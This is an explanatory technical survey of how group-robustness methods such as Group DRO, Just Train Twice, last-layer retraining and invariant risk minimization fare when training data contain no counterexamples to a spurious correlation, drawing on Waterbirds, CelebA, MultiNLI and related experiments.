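Suppose someone trains on all 4,795 Waterbirds images but forgets to list waterbirds on land as a group, and the model can use only the 16 possible rules based on bird type and background. Standard training picks the bird rule, which predicts the label from the bird alone, because it is the only rule that makes no errors. Group DRO over the three listed groups can't distinguish the bird rule from the AND rule, which predicts "waterbird" only for a waterbird on water. Both rules are optimal for those groups, but the AND rule gets every waterbird on land wrong.

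The proposition is fairly weak. It guarantees only that such a group exists, and the first consequence does no harm by itself. Gourabathina and colleagues say they don't claim that every omitted group suffers. The proposition also doesn't cover a group that is absent from the data. In the example, standard training beats the AND rule only because of the 56 images that Group DRO ignores. Without those images, standard training couldn't distinguish the two rules either. Adding an omitted group to the list fixes the omission, but a group absent from the data requires new examples or an assumption that replaces them.

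### Looking for counterexamples among a model's errors

Group DRO needs a group label for every training image. *Just Train Twice* avoids this by using a first model's mistakes to find images that probably belong to minority groups. The method trains the first model for a limited number of passes through the data and collects the training images it misclassifies, called the error set. It then trains a second model, repeating each image in the error set many times. Stopping the first model early is essential, because a fully trained network might make no mistakes on the training data and leave the error set empty.

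On Waterbirds, the error set included 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). This group made up 19.1% of the error set, compared with 1.2% of the training data. The second model reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.7%, compared with 72.6% for standard training and 91.4% for Group DRO. When the researchers replaced every image in the error set with a random one from the same group, worst-group accuracy was still 86%. So the method seems to work because of which groups the error set contains, rather than which images.

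Under complete correlation, the error set can't contain the helpful groups. A first model that uses the background makes no errors once it has learned the rule, and any errors before then are on majority images. Even in the original data, the published proportions imply that waterbirds on water, a majority group, make up a little over half of the error set. The paper's explanation is that waterbirds are the rarer class. Repeating these images does help somewhat, since removing them from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy by six points. With no minority images, the second stage would mainly be a rough way to balance the classes.

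The method could then fail without warning, as a more recent variant illustrates. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) trains a network fully, blurs each training image and flags the images for which the network's answer changes. The idea is that the network has memorized the counterexamples individually, which makes its answers for them fragile. On Waterbirds, the procedure flagged 70% of the minority images and only 6% of the majority images. Giving the flagged images more weight raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single training run. But because the majority is so large, it supplied 293 of the 462 flagged images. If the minority images had been absent and the network had responded to blur in the same way, the procedure would still have flagged about 293 images, and its output would not have shown that they included no counterexamples.

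Related methods replace the error set with continuous weights. *Learning from Failure* trains a deliberately biased model alongside the final one and weights each image by the biased model's loss divided by the sum of the two models' losses. If both models use the background and fit the images equally well, every weight is about one half, and the method is equivalent to standard training. Gourabathina and colleagues give more weight to images for which the first model assigns a low probability to the correct label. These weights are also equal if the model is equally confident about all the images.

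All these methods have settings to tune, such as when to stop training the first model, and tuning usually requires examples of every group too. *Just Train Twice* chose the settings with the best worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy on the Waterbirds test images from 86.7% to 62.5%, which is worse than standard training. The validation set can be quite small, and 119 images were enough on Waterbirds. But if it has the same gap as the training data, it can't be used to measure accuracy on the missing group.

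### Retraining the last layer

A typical image network turns a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer adds them up with learned weights to score each class. In Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues train the whole network in the standard way, then replace only the last layer with a new one fitted to a small held-out set in which all groups are the same size. To build this set, they keep every example of the smallest group and randomly sample the same number from each of the others. They repeat the sampling and fitting ten times and average the resulting weights.

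DFR reached 92.9% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 74.9% for the original network. The held-out images came from the benchmark's evenly split validation set, so DFR had far more balanced data than an ordinary project would have. If a group is missing from the held-out set, the balancing step reduces every other group to zero images as well.

Leaving out the empty group doesn't solve the problem. Imagine that the network has one feature $b$ for the bird and one feature $s$ for the background, both equal to 1 for "water" and 0 for "land". A new last layer could compute any of these scores and answer "waterbird" when the result is positive:

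- $b - 0.5$, the bird rule
- $s - 0.5$, the background rule
- $b + s - 1.5$, the AND rule

With a single missing group, the first and third scores both classify all the held-out images correctly. Under complete correlation, $b = s$ for every image, so $\alpha b + (1-\alpha)s - 0.5$ gives the same scores for every value of $\alpha$. Kirichenko and colleagues add a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values, which pushes the last layer's weights on unnecessary features toward zero. That sum is 1 for every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so the penalty doesn't favor any of these values either. If one feature has larger values than the other, the penalty favors it, whether or not it is the core feature.

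DFR shows more precisely than the other methods where the difficulty lies. Kirichenko and colleagues found that networks often learn usable features of the bird even when the training data contain no counterexamples. In such cases, counterexamples are needed mainly to decide how much weight each feature should get, and a few new labeled images may be enough for that.

### Comparing environments

Invariant learning uses training data from several environments, such as different places or years. Each example is labeled with its environment, but not necessarily with its group. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow pictures from two countries, where 80% of the cows stand in green pastures in one country and 90% in the other. The link between cows and pastures is strong in both countries, but its strength varies, which suggests that it is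 spurious. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment.

In practice, researchers add a penalty to the usual loss. Let $\Phi$ be the model and $R^e$ its average loss in environment $e$. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\sum_{e}\left[R^e(\Phi) + \lambda\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial w}R^e(w\,\Phi)\Big|_{w=1}\right)^{2}\right],$$

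where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The derivative shows whether the model would do better in that environment if all its scores were slightly larger or smaller, that is, if it were more or less confident.

Suppose a model uses only the background, and the background matches the label with probability $p_e$ in environment $e$. If the model's score is $a$ in favor of the matching label, its confidence is $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$, and for the standard logistic loss the derivative works out to

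$$a\,\big(\sigma(a) - p_e\big).$$

The penalty in each environment is zero if the model's confidence equals the rate at which the feature matches the label there. If that rate is 80% in one environment and 90% in the other, no single confidence avoids a penalty in both. A model that is 85% confident, for example, is overconfident in the first and underconfident in the second. A feature that matches the label 75% of the time in every environment incurs no penalty at 75% confidence, so a large enough $\lambda$ makes it the better choice even though it is less accurate.

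IRM needs counterexamples, even though it doesn't need group labels. Under complete correlation, $p_e$ is 100% in every environment. As a model that relies on the background becomes more confident, its penalty approaches zero, just as it does for the bird rule. Recording more environments wouldn't help, because match rates can differ only if at least one environment has a rate below 100%, which means it contains counterexamples.

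The case of a single missing group is less obvious, because how often bird and background match can still vary between environments. Landbirds on water might be common in one environment and rare in another, which would be evidence against the background rule. But if waterbirds on land are missing everywhere and the labels are clean, the AND rule, which predicts "waterbird" only when the image shows both a waterbird and water, is perfect in every environment. It is therefore invariant, so IRM does not rule it out.

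Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested how much training environments must differ for IRM to work. They inserted words into texts so that the words matched the label at different rates in two training environments, then reversed the match in the test data. With match rates of 70% and 90%, a model trained the standard way predicted whether readers had found a book review helpful with 11.7% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for IRM. Even small differences between the environments were often enough for IRM to start discarding the inserted words, and larger differences tended to help more. When the two environments were identical, IRM gave the same result as standard training. All the match rates were below 100%, so there were plenty of counterexamples throughout.

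The correlation can be complete in one environment if it isn't in another. In a second experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues inserted actors' names into film reviews. The names matched the review's sentiment 100% of the time in one environment and 85% in the other. Standard training reached 87.0% accuracy on test reviews with a matching name and 57.4% on those with a misleading one. IRM with a strong penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracies of 72.6% and 67.1%, but lost some accuracy on unmodified reviews.

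Some methods try to infer environments that nobody has recorded. EIIL, the method from *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (2020), starts with a reference model from standard training. It then looks for a split of the data that makes this model's predictions violate invariance as much as possible. Ideally, the reference model relies on the spurious attribute, and the split separates examples that follow the correlation from examples that break it. In the paper's tests on coloured digits, EIIL worked well when more than 20% of the labels were wrong, which made colour more predictive than shape. It failed when fewer than 10% were wrong, because the reference model then relied mostly on shape.

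Chen, Xiong and colleagues prove in *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* that the optimal invariant model still uses any spurious correlation that is equally strong in all the inferred groups. This can happen even when the training data contains counterexamples. Suppose the background matches the label in 95% of bird images and a photographer's watermark matches the label in 80%, independently of the background for each kind of bird. EIIL would split the images by whether the background matches the label. The watermark would match equally often in both groups, so the final model would rely on it.

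Under complete correlation, no split can meet this requirement, because the background matches the bird in every training image and therefore in every subset of them. Lin and colleagues propose a method that infers environments from additional information about each example, such as the time or place of recording, which can reveal variation that the images and labels alone don't show. But if every waterbird in the collection was on water and every landbird on land, sorting the photographs by date or place would only produce smaller collections with the same perfect match.

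## What happened in experiments when groups were removed?

To test what happens without counterexamples, researchers have deleted groups from standard datasets, trained classifiers on the remaining examples and tested them on every group. A large benchmark offers related evidence from datasets where whole attribute values are new at test time. The three designs answer different questions:

| Design | Missing from training | Reported figure |
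|---|---|---|
| Complete correlation | All minority groups | Worst-group accuracy |
| One group at a time | Any one group, including the largest | Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the choice of group |
| Unseen attributes | Mostly whole attribute values, such as a new kind of background | Change in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training |

Results from different designs can't be compared directly, because the designs delete different data and measure different things. Studies also tune their models differently, which matters even when every group is present. On the ordinary Waterbirds data, *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists a worst-group accuracy of 91.4% for Group DRO. The benchmark by Yang and colleagues lists 73.1%, from a setting without background labels, where Group DRO could only treat the two kinds of bird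 as groups. The safest comparisons are therefore between methods within one study.

### Removing every counterexample

Lee and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind on several datasets, deleting the minority groups from the training data and leaving the test data intact. Besides Waterbirds-CC, they built similar versions of two other datasets. For the CelebA portraits, they replaced the usual hair-colour task with four new pairs of attributes. In CelebA-CC-1, the label is whether the mouth is slightly open and the spurious attribute is lipstick. In CelebA-CC-2, the label is whether the person is annotated as attractive and the spurious attribute is a smile.

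Each example in MultiNLI-CC is a pair of sentences, labeled by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The spurious attribute is the presence of a negation word such as "never", which is common in contradictions. "Complete correlation" is a slightly loose name here, because the presence or absence of negation can at best separate contradictions from the other two labels.

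Each cell gives average accuracy and then worst-group accuracy, in percent. Random guessing would score 50% on both measures for the first three datasets and 33.3% for MultiNLI-CC:

| | Waterbirds-CC | CelebA-CC-1 | CelebA-CC-2 | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 60.5 / 7.0 | 70.9 / 57.0 | 73.1 / 41.1 | 53.2 / 22.8 |
| **Just Train Twice** | 44.6 / 26.5 | 71.4 / 51.2 | 78.7 / 59.8 | 80.0 / 40.5 |
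| **Group DRO** | 55.6 / 47.1 | 71.6 / 59.3 | 71.6 / 61.3 | 79.1 / 39.8 |

On Waterbirds-CC, Group DRO had a higher worst-group accuracy than standard training (47.1% against 7.0%), but its network was close to guessing on all the test images. Bird and background match in half of these images, so the average accuracy of 55.6% is the mean of the accuracies on the matching and non-matching halves. Accuracy on the non-matching half is at least 47.1%, so accuracy on the matching half is at most 2 × 55.6 − 47.1 = 64.1%. The network therefore misclassified more than a third of the test images from the two groups it had trained on, although a simple rule based on the background would classify all of them correctly. Its worst-group accuracy was still higher because guessing does better on the non-matching images than relying confidently on the background.

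Worst-group accuracy generally has this weakness when the correlation is complete. An untrained network scores about 50% on every group, while one that has learned the background rule scores about zero on two of them. Choosing the training checkpoint with the best worst-group accuracy could therefore select a network that has learned almost nothing.

The 7.0% for standard training may also be unusually low. In the same paper, an ordinary ensemble of two independently trained networks scored 34.8% on Waterbirds-CC, which is still worse than random guessing but suggests that the exact figure depends on details of training.

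The CelebA results are more mixed. On CelebA-CC-1, all three methods beat 50% on the worst group, and on CelebA-CC-2 only standard training fell short. Lee and colleagues also tested two further pairs. With wavy hair as the label and high cheekbones as the spurious attribute, standard training reached 71.9% and Group DRO 83.7%, both better than the 67.1% for the remedy that the paper proposes. With heavy makeup as the label and big lips as the spurious attribute, they reached only 23.0% and 21.7%. (The paper's two tables disagree about *Just Train Twice* on CelebA, apparently because one of them has scores in the wrong columns, so its results for these last two pairs are unreliable.)

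With standard training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 23.0% to 71.9% across the four CelebA training sets, none of which contained a counterexample. A score above 50% is consistent with the proof that no algorithm can guarantee one, because the proof covers both possible meanings of the labels. The network that scored 71.9% on wavy hair would score at most 28.1% on the missing groups if cheekbones were the core feature. It did well because it happened to rely more on the feature that the researchers had chosen as the label.

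On MultiNLI-CC, Group DRO's average accuracy is 79.1%, close to the 81.4% that *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* reports for the ordinary dataset. Its worst-group accuracy is only 39.8%, compared with 77.7% on the ordinary dataset, so the problem would not have been visible from average accuracy alone. The two studies differ in other ways, but probably not enough to explain a gap of 38 points.

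### Newer networks

Two studies from 2026 repeated the Waterbirds experiment. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) trained ResNet-50, a standard image network from 2015, with and without the two minority groups. In *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, Zaazou and Thomas (2026) used CLIP and SigLIP 2, which had already been trained on very large collections of captioned images. They either fitted only a new last layer or also fine-tuned the network's existing parameters.

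The worst-group accuracies, in percent, were:

| Study | Network and method | Some counterexamples | No counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roder and Schweighofer | ResNet-50, standard training | 74.9 | 33.4 |
| | ResNet-50, Group DRO | 82.2 | 27.6 |
| | ResNet-50, last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.7 | 15.1 |
| Zaazou and Thomas | CLIP, new last layer | 61.6 | 24.5 |
| | CLIP, fine-tuned | 72.6 | 23.8 |
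| | SigLIP 2, new last layer | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| | SigLIP 2, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 19.4 |

Every score in the last column is well below 50%. DFR scored highest of the methods in the table when it had counterexamples and lowest when it didn't. One might expect this, because DFR relies on a balanced set of examples to choose between features.

The experiments agree more on the overall failure than on how the methods rank. Lee and colleagues found that Group DRO scored far above standard training on Waterbirds-CC, but Roder and Schweighofer found that it scored about six points below. Roder and Schweighofer chose checkpoints by ordinary validation accuracy, which doesn't reward a network for guessing. Without counterexamples, strong data augmentation and two other robustness methods also scored below standard training, between 15.9% and 22.2%. Only one established method did well, at 79.1%, and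 it had been given the exact outline of every bird.

Yang and colleagues found that larger and more varied pretraining collections consistently raised worst-group accuracy in their benchmark. But CLIP and SigLIP 2 did no better than ResNet-50 here once the counterexamples were gone, and fitting them to the data did harm. Without any training on Waterbirds, CLIP had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3% when it classified images by comparing them with a written description of each class. Fitting a new last layer raised that to 61.6% when 5% of the training images were counterexamples, but lowered it to 24.5% when none were.

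The same researchers found an even larger fall when they trained classifiers to recognise gender from images of women in kitchens and men on construction sites. CLIP's worst-group accuracy was 48.3% without further training, 23.4% after fitting a last layer to data with a 95% correlation, and 5.3% with a 100% correlation. For SigLIP 2, the figures were 64.2%, 32.3% and 9.3%. In this task, training lowered worst-group accuracy even when the data included some counterexamples.

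However, scores without training vary a lot between set-ups. Roder and Schweighofer measured only 31.5% for CLIP on the same benchmark. They got 70.6% from Qwen3-VL, a model that can follow written instructions about images, by telling it to ignore the background. Its score dropped significantly without that instruction, which means much of the result came from human knowledge about which feature was irrelevant.

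Waterbirds consists of pasted images, and the pasting might have caused the failures, so Zaazou and Thomas also used ordinary photographs from CounterAnimal, a collection that shows animals in both common and unusual surroundings. They chose two pairs of similar birds, such as ptarmigans and prairie chickens, and trained on photographs in which each species appeared in only one kind of surroundings. Fine-tuned CLIP and SigLIP 2 models had worst-group accuracies between 14.7% and 31.9%, similar to the Waterbirds results.

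Datasets with similar names can be made differently, which matters when comparing studies. For example, *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) uses Waterbirds-100, which has a perfect correlation like Waterbirds-CC but follows a different research group's protocol.

### Removing one group at a time

When only one group is missing, some counterexamples remain, so the outcome is harder to predict. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) removed one group from the training and validation sets, trained each method on the rest and tested it on all groups. They did this for each group in turn and averaged the results.

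They included two methods based on logit adjustment, which corrects the raw scores (logits) that a network gives to each class during training. The correction depends on how common each combination of label and attribute is, so that learning the association itself does less to improve the network's fit to the training data.

Each cell gives worst-group accuracy with all groups present, followed by the average after removing one:

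| | Waterbirds | CelebA (blond hair) | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Standard training** | 62.3 → 43.0 | 52.0 → 39.0 | 68.0 → 7.5 |
| **Group DRO** | 87.3 → 42.3 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 57.0 → 34.3 |
| **Logit correction** | 88.7 → 75.5 | 90.0 → 57.4 | 74.3 → 54.3 |
| **Supervised logit adjustment** | 89.7 → 77.3 | 86.7 → 57.4 | 71.7 → 55.0 |

(The paper's main table gives 75.3% instead of 77.3% for supervised logit adjustment on Waterbirds, but the scores for the individual groups average 77.3%.)

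Group DRO lost 45 points on Waterbirds and ended up level with standard training. The two logit methods lost only 12 or 13 points there, but they lost more than Group DRO on CelebA. None of these four methods was best on all three datasets. The paper's own method, which assumes that labels and attributes combine in a particular way, had the highest average on each dataset.

These averages cover very different experiments, because the groups range from tiny to enormous. Here are the separate worst-group accuracies for Waterbirds:

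| Group removed | Images removed | Standard training | Group DRO | Supervised logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Landbird on land** | 3,498 | 67.0 | 59.7 | 82.3 |
| **Landbird on water** | 184 | 28.0 | 11.7 | 78.7 |
| **Waterbird on land** | 56 | 38.3 | 67.0 | 79.3 |
| **Waterbird on water** | 1,057 | 38.7 | 31.0 | 69.0 |

Removing more images didn't always do more harm. Removing the landbirds on land took away 73% of the training set, yet standard training did slightly better afterwards (67.0%) than with the full dataset (62.3%). The deleted images had provided most of the evidence linking background to bird type. Without them, every landbird in the training data is on water, so a land background no longer suggests a landbird.

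By contrast, removing the 184 landbirds on water reduced Group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 11.7%. Every remaining training image with a water background shows a waterbird, so the OR rule, which answers "waterbird" if either the bird or the background indicates one, fits the training data perfectly. The network appears to have learned something close to this rule. Accuracy averaged 70.7% across the four groups, and therefore about 90% across the three groups other than the worst one, which was presumably the group missing from training.

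Removing the waterbirds on land makes the AND rule fit the training data perfectly, and a network that followed it exactly would have a worst-group accuracy of zero. But Group DRO reached 67.0%, compared with 38.3% for standard training. Giving more weight to the remaining counterexamples, the landbirds on water, seems to have helped with the missing group too. Group DRO's objective doesn't guarantee this, but the result shows that the method can still help when a group is missing.

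On MultiNLI, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy averaged 34.3% across the removals, but no individual result was close to that. According to *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026), the three groups without a negation word have between 57,498 and 67,376 training examples each, while the three with one have between 1,521 and 11,158. When Mahajan and colleagues removed one of the large groups, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy was between 0 and 1.7%. Every remaining example with that group's label contained a negation word, so a network could learn to give the label only when it found one. When they removed one of the small groups, worst-group accuracy was between 57.3% and 74.0%, no worse than the 57.0% with all groups present.

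That 57.0% is a weak starting point. It is 11 points below standard training in the same study and about 21 points below the 77.7% that *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* lists for Group DRO on the same dataset. The size of the average drop on MultiNLI is therefore not very informative, and the drop to nearly zero after removing a large group is much clearer evidence.

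Standard training was more sensitive to missing groups on MultiNLI, where its worst-group accuracy fell from 68.0% to between 14.0% and 20.0% even when only a small group was removed. On CelebA, its worst-group accuracy fell to 4.0% when blond women, who make up most of the blond class, were removed. Group DRO, a group-robust method, still reached 71.7%.

In other datasets, removing one group mattered less. CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxic language, has 16 groups. Group DRO's average there fell from 64.7% to 61.6%, and standard training's from 61.0% to 55.9%. A version of CelebA with five attributes has 32 groups, and both methods had a worst-group accuracy of zero even with every group in the training data, so a very low score after a deletion doesn't by itself show that the deletion caused it.

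### Unseen attributes in a large benchmark

The benchmark by Yang and colleagues is much broader, with 20 algorithms, 12 datasets and more than 10,000 trained models. One of its experiments splits each network into a feature extractor and a classifier that uses the features to choose a label. The researchers trained each part either in the standard way or with balanced data, and compared worst-group accuracy.

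The changes relative to standard training, in percentage points, depended on the main problem in each dataset:

| Main problem | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Some attribute values are rare | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Some classes are rare | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Some attributes are unseen in training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The last row is only weak evidence that balancing fails when groups are missing, because an unseen attribute, like the desert in the earlier example, isn't the same as a missing combination of label and attribute. Of the three datasets with unseen attributes, only NICO++ has a table of labels and attributes with some empty cells. The other two, ImageNetBG and Living17, have no attribute labels, so balancing could only mean giving each class the same weight.

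The classes in ImageNetBG and Living17 were probably already balanced. Each training set divides exactly by its number of classes, giving 20,334 images per class in ImageNetBG and 2,340 in Living17. Three ways of reweighting the classes also gave exactly the same worst-group accuracy as standard training, 76.8% on ImageNetBG and 27.7% on Living17, as expected if the classes were the same size. If so, the change of −0.4 points mostly shows that balancing has no effect when the classes are already balanced.

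NICO++ is more relevant, but the usual remedies made little difference in two studies that used it. In the benchmark's main results, standard training reached 35.0%, Group DRO 31.1% and last-layer retraining 38.0%, with margins of up to about four points. Mahajan and colleagues found similar scores, with 35.3% for standard training and 36.7% for Group DRO.

### How widely the methods fail

Experiments on Waterbirds strongly support the claim that "these methods fail" without counterexamples when the correlation is complete. Three research teams found that standard training, Group DRO and several other common remedies all fell below 50% accuracy on the worst group, with both older and newer networks. But the claim is too strong as a general statement about every kind of gap in the training data, because complete correlation doesn't always cause failure on CelebA, and Group DRO can still help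 when only one group is missing.

Roder and Schweighofer's comparison of two versions of a dog-image dataset gives a better idea of what the counterexamples contribute. The dataset, Spawrious, has computer-generated pictures of four breeds on six backgrounds, and the test combinations of breed and background never occur in training. In one version, a tenth of each breed's training images have a background that all four breeds share, which partly breaks the correlation. In the other, each breed has two backgrounds and shares both with one other breed, so the background always narrows the answer to two breeds.

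With the shared background, Group DRO beat standard training at all three levels of difficulty, by 2.8, 20.4 and 8.4 points. Without it, Group DRO trailed at all three levels by three to four points, which is roughly the variation between runs. Even a few images that weaken the association can therefore make Group DRO useful on combinations it has never seen. Standard training reached 81.1% on the easiest version without the shared background, where random guessing would give 25%. On the same researchers' dataset of computer-generated vehicles, which has the same structure, standard training reached only 9.5% and Group DRO 4.8%.

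All of these gaps are artificial. Researchers created most of them by deleting groups from datasets that had them, and NICO++ has groups with no training images because its preparation discards every group with fewer than 75 images. The experiments isolate the effect of missing groups, since the remaining images don't change. A real gap could come with other differences that deleting a group from Waterbirds doesn't reproduce. If every photographer of waterbirds worked from a boat, the waterbirds would differ from the landbirds in camera angle and distance as well as background, so a network could rely on any of several spurious attributes.

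## Which feature does a network learn when both fit, and how many counterexamples change that?

If two features both fit the training labels, the network's inductive bias determines which one it uses. Researchers have studied this bias by training networks on data in which several features predict the label, then testing which features the networks depend on. Some have also added small numbers of counterexamples to find how many it takes to change which features the network uses.

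### Simplicity bias

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to arrive at simple rules. Researchers often use it to explain why large neural networks work on new data even though they could memorize the training set. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that the same tendency can make a network ignore a useful feature completely.

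They needed to measure how simple a feature is, so they started with artificial data in which each feature is a single number. Their measure is the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify the data as well as possible from that feature alone. One cut separates the two classes for a "linear" feature. In a "five-slab" feature, the classes alternate in five bands along the number line, so separating them takes four cuts.

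One of their datasets has 50 features per example, one linear and 49 complex ones with five slabs each, and every feature predicts the label perfectly. After training, they shuffled some of the features between examples, which breaks the link between those features and the label. Shuffling the linear feature reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, but shuffling all 49 complex features didn't change the predictions. This happened with three types of network, and one type still used only the linear feature when there were 249 complex ones. The networks were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100% accuracy with them when the linear feature was absent.

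Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for a network with one hidden layer, trained on data with one linear feature, one three-slab feature and many inputs that are pure noise. With high probability, a few steps of training give the linear feature roughly $\sqrt{d}$ times the weight of the three-slab feature, where $d$ is the number of inputs. The three-slab feature's weight hardly moves from its random starting value. The network still classifies new data from the same source almost perfectly, so test accuracy wouldn't show that it had learned only one of the two features.

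Their image experiment is closer to the bird problem. Each image joins a handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset to a small photograph from the CIFAR-10 dataset. The digit is 0 when the photograph shows a car and 1 when it shows a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photographs did not change their predictions. Yet one of these networks reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

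In that experiment the digit was also slightly more reliable than the photograph, so simplicity may not be the whole explanation. A further test with artificial data removes this doubt, because the linear feature was now right for only 95% of the examples, while every seven-slab feature was still right for all of them. The networks used the linear feature anyway and got about 95% of the test examples right. They fitted more than 98% of the training examples, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. These exceptions made up about 5% of the training data, the same share as in Waterbirds, and were too few to make the networks use a better feature.

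It is less clear how much of this carries over to ordinary photographs. Shah and colleagues hypothesise that spurious features are usually the simple ones. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that researchers have used partly artificial images because there is no general definition of a feature. Nobody can count the straight pieces needed to recognise a waterbird, for example. When Lee and colleagues removed every counterexample from the CelebA portraits, standard training sometimes produced a network that relied mostly on the core feature, so the spurious attribute isn't always the easier one to learn.

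### Pretraining and architecture

Most image networks start from values learned on a large collection of images, and this pretraining changes which features they use later. Benoit and colleagues measured the effect by applying standard training to Waterbirds without counterexamples, using ten combinations of network and starting point. All the pretraining used ImageNet-1k, but some methods learned from its labels ("supervised") and others from the images alone ("self-supervised").

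| Network | Starting point | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-50** | Random values | 8.6 |
| | Self-supervised, SwAV | 7.0 |
| | Self-supervised, SimCLRv2 | 9.2 |
| | Self-supervised, MoCo-v2 | 35.6 |
| | Supervised, hardened against small image changes | 20.9 |
| | Supervised | 30.1 |
| **Vision transformer** | Random values | 13.5 |
| | Self-supervised, DINO | 9.2 |
| | Self-supervised, MAE | 11.9 |
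| | Supervised | 33.1 |

Supervised pretraining raised worst-group accuracy by about 20 points for both networks. One plausible reason is that the ImageNet labels include many bird species, so a network has to tell birds apart to predict them. But labels can't be the only explanation, because MoCo-v2 did even better without them. SwAV used the same network and images as MoCo-v2 and scored 29 points lower.

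None of the ten came close to 50%, so pretraining reduced the networks' reliance on the background but didn't remove it. It's also hard to know in advance which pretrained network to start from. The MAE network had the highest accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning, but it was one of the weaker choices here. MoCo-v2, the best on Waterbirds, reached only 25.2% on Office-Home, where a network learns 65 kinds of object from product photographs and clip art and must then recognise them in everyday photographs. The supervised vision transformer reached 75.9%.

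A network's design also affects which feature it learns, even without pretraining. Atanov and colleagues, whose work Benoit and colleagues built on, looked for ways of dividing the CIFAR-10 photographs into two classes that a given type of network learns consistently. They counted a division as consistently learned if two networks of that type, trained from different random starting values, agreed on new images. Many such divisions look nothing like human categories. When they made one of these divisions agree with the intended labels in training and disagree in testing, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 20%.

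Benoit and colleagues took one division that suited a fully connected network and another that suited ResNet-18, a small image network. They kept only the training images on which both divisions agreed with the intended labels, so all three rules fitted the data perfectly. To find out which rule each network had learned, they trained a second network to disagree with the first on unlabeled images. This method recovers the intended labels only if the unlabeled images contradict the rule the first network uses.

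When the images contradicted the rule meant for the fully connected network, the procedure reached 89.2% accuracy with that network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. When they contradicted the other rule, it reached 55.4% and 77.0%, respectively. The training images were the same throughout, so the two types of network had apparently learned different rules. The phrase "the simplest feature" is therefore slightly misleading, because how easy a feature is to learn depends on the network.

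### When the best classifier uses both features

In Shah and colleagues' experiments, networks relied on one feature and ignored the others. A network can also fail by combining the core feature with the spurious one, even without a simplicity bias.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that makes this easy to calculate by reducing each image to two noisy measurements, one of the core feature and one of the spurious attribute. In the simplest version, the first measurement follows a bell curve centred on $+\sqrt{m_1}$ for waterbirds and $-\sqrt{m_1}$ for landbirds, with a standard deviation of 1. The second is centred on $\pm\sqrt{m_2}$, depending on the background. $m_1$ and $m_2$ are called separabilities, and a feature with a higher separability is easier to read. With a separability of 2, a classifier that uses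 only that measurement identifies the feature correctly 92% of the time.

The classifier adds up the evidence from the two measurements. It gives the background a relative weight $\tau$, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means treating it as equally good evidence for its separability. It can also add a constant $b$ that favors one class. If $b$ is zero, the accuracy on a group is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{m_1 + s\,\tau\, m_2}{\sqrt{m_1 + \tau^2 m_2}}\right),$$

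where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. The sign $s$ is $+1$ for groups where background and bird match and $-1$ for groups where they don't.

Under complete correlation with two equally common classes, the most accurate classifier for the training distribution has $\tau = 1$ and $b = 0$. Both measurements then carry information about the label, so ignoring one would waste evidence. If both separabilities are 2, the formula gives:

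- $\Phi(4/\sqrt{4}) = \Phi(2)$, or about 98%, on the groups in the training data
- $\Phi(0/\sqrt{4}) = \Phi(0)$, or 50%, on the missing groups, where the two pieces of evidence cancel out

With balanced training data, the best classifier has $\tau = 0$ and is correct about 92% of the time on every group. Using the background therefore raises accuracy by six points on the training distribution and lowers it by 42 points on the missing groups. If the background is easier to read than the bird, with a separability of 4, the evidence from the two no longer cancels out, and accuracy on the missing groups falls to $\Phi(-2/\sqrt{6})$, or about 21%.

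These numbers are worked examples from the paper's formula, not experimental results. They show that a learning algorithm with no preference for simple rules would still fail on the missing groups, because it would use all the evidence that the training data supports. The background adds useful evidence because the bird is hard to make out in some images.

Solving the paper's equations for partial correlations shows how accuracy on the minority groups changes as counterexamples are added:

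| Counterexamples in the training data | Accuracy on minority groups, background separability 2 | Accuracy on minority groups, background separability 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 21% |
| 1% | 56% | 34% |
| 5% | 71% | 65% |
| 10% | 79% | 76% |
| 25% | 87% | 86% |
| 50% (balanced) | 92% | 92% |

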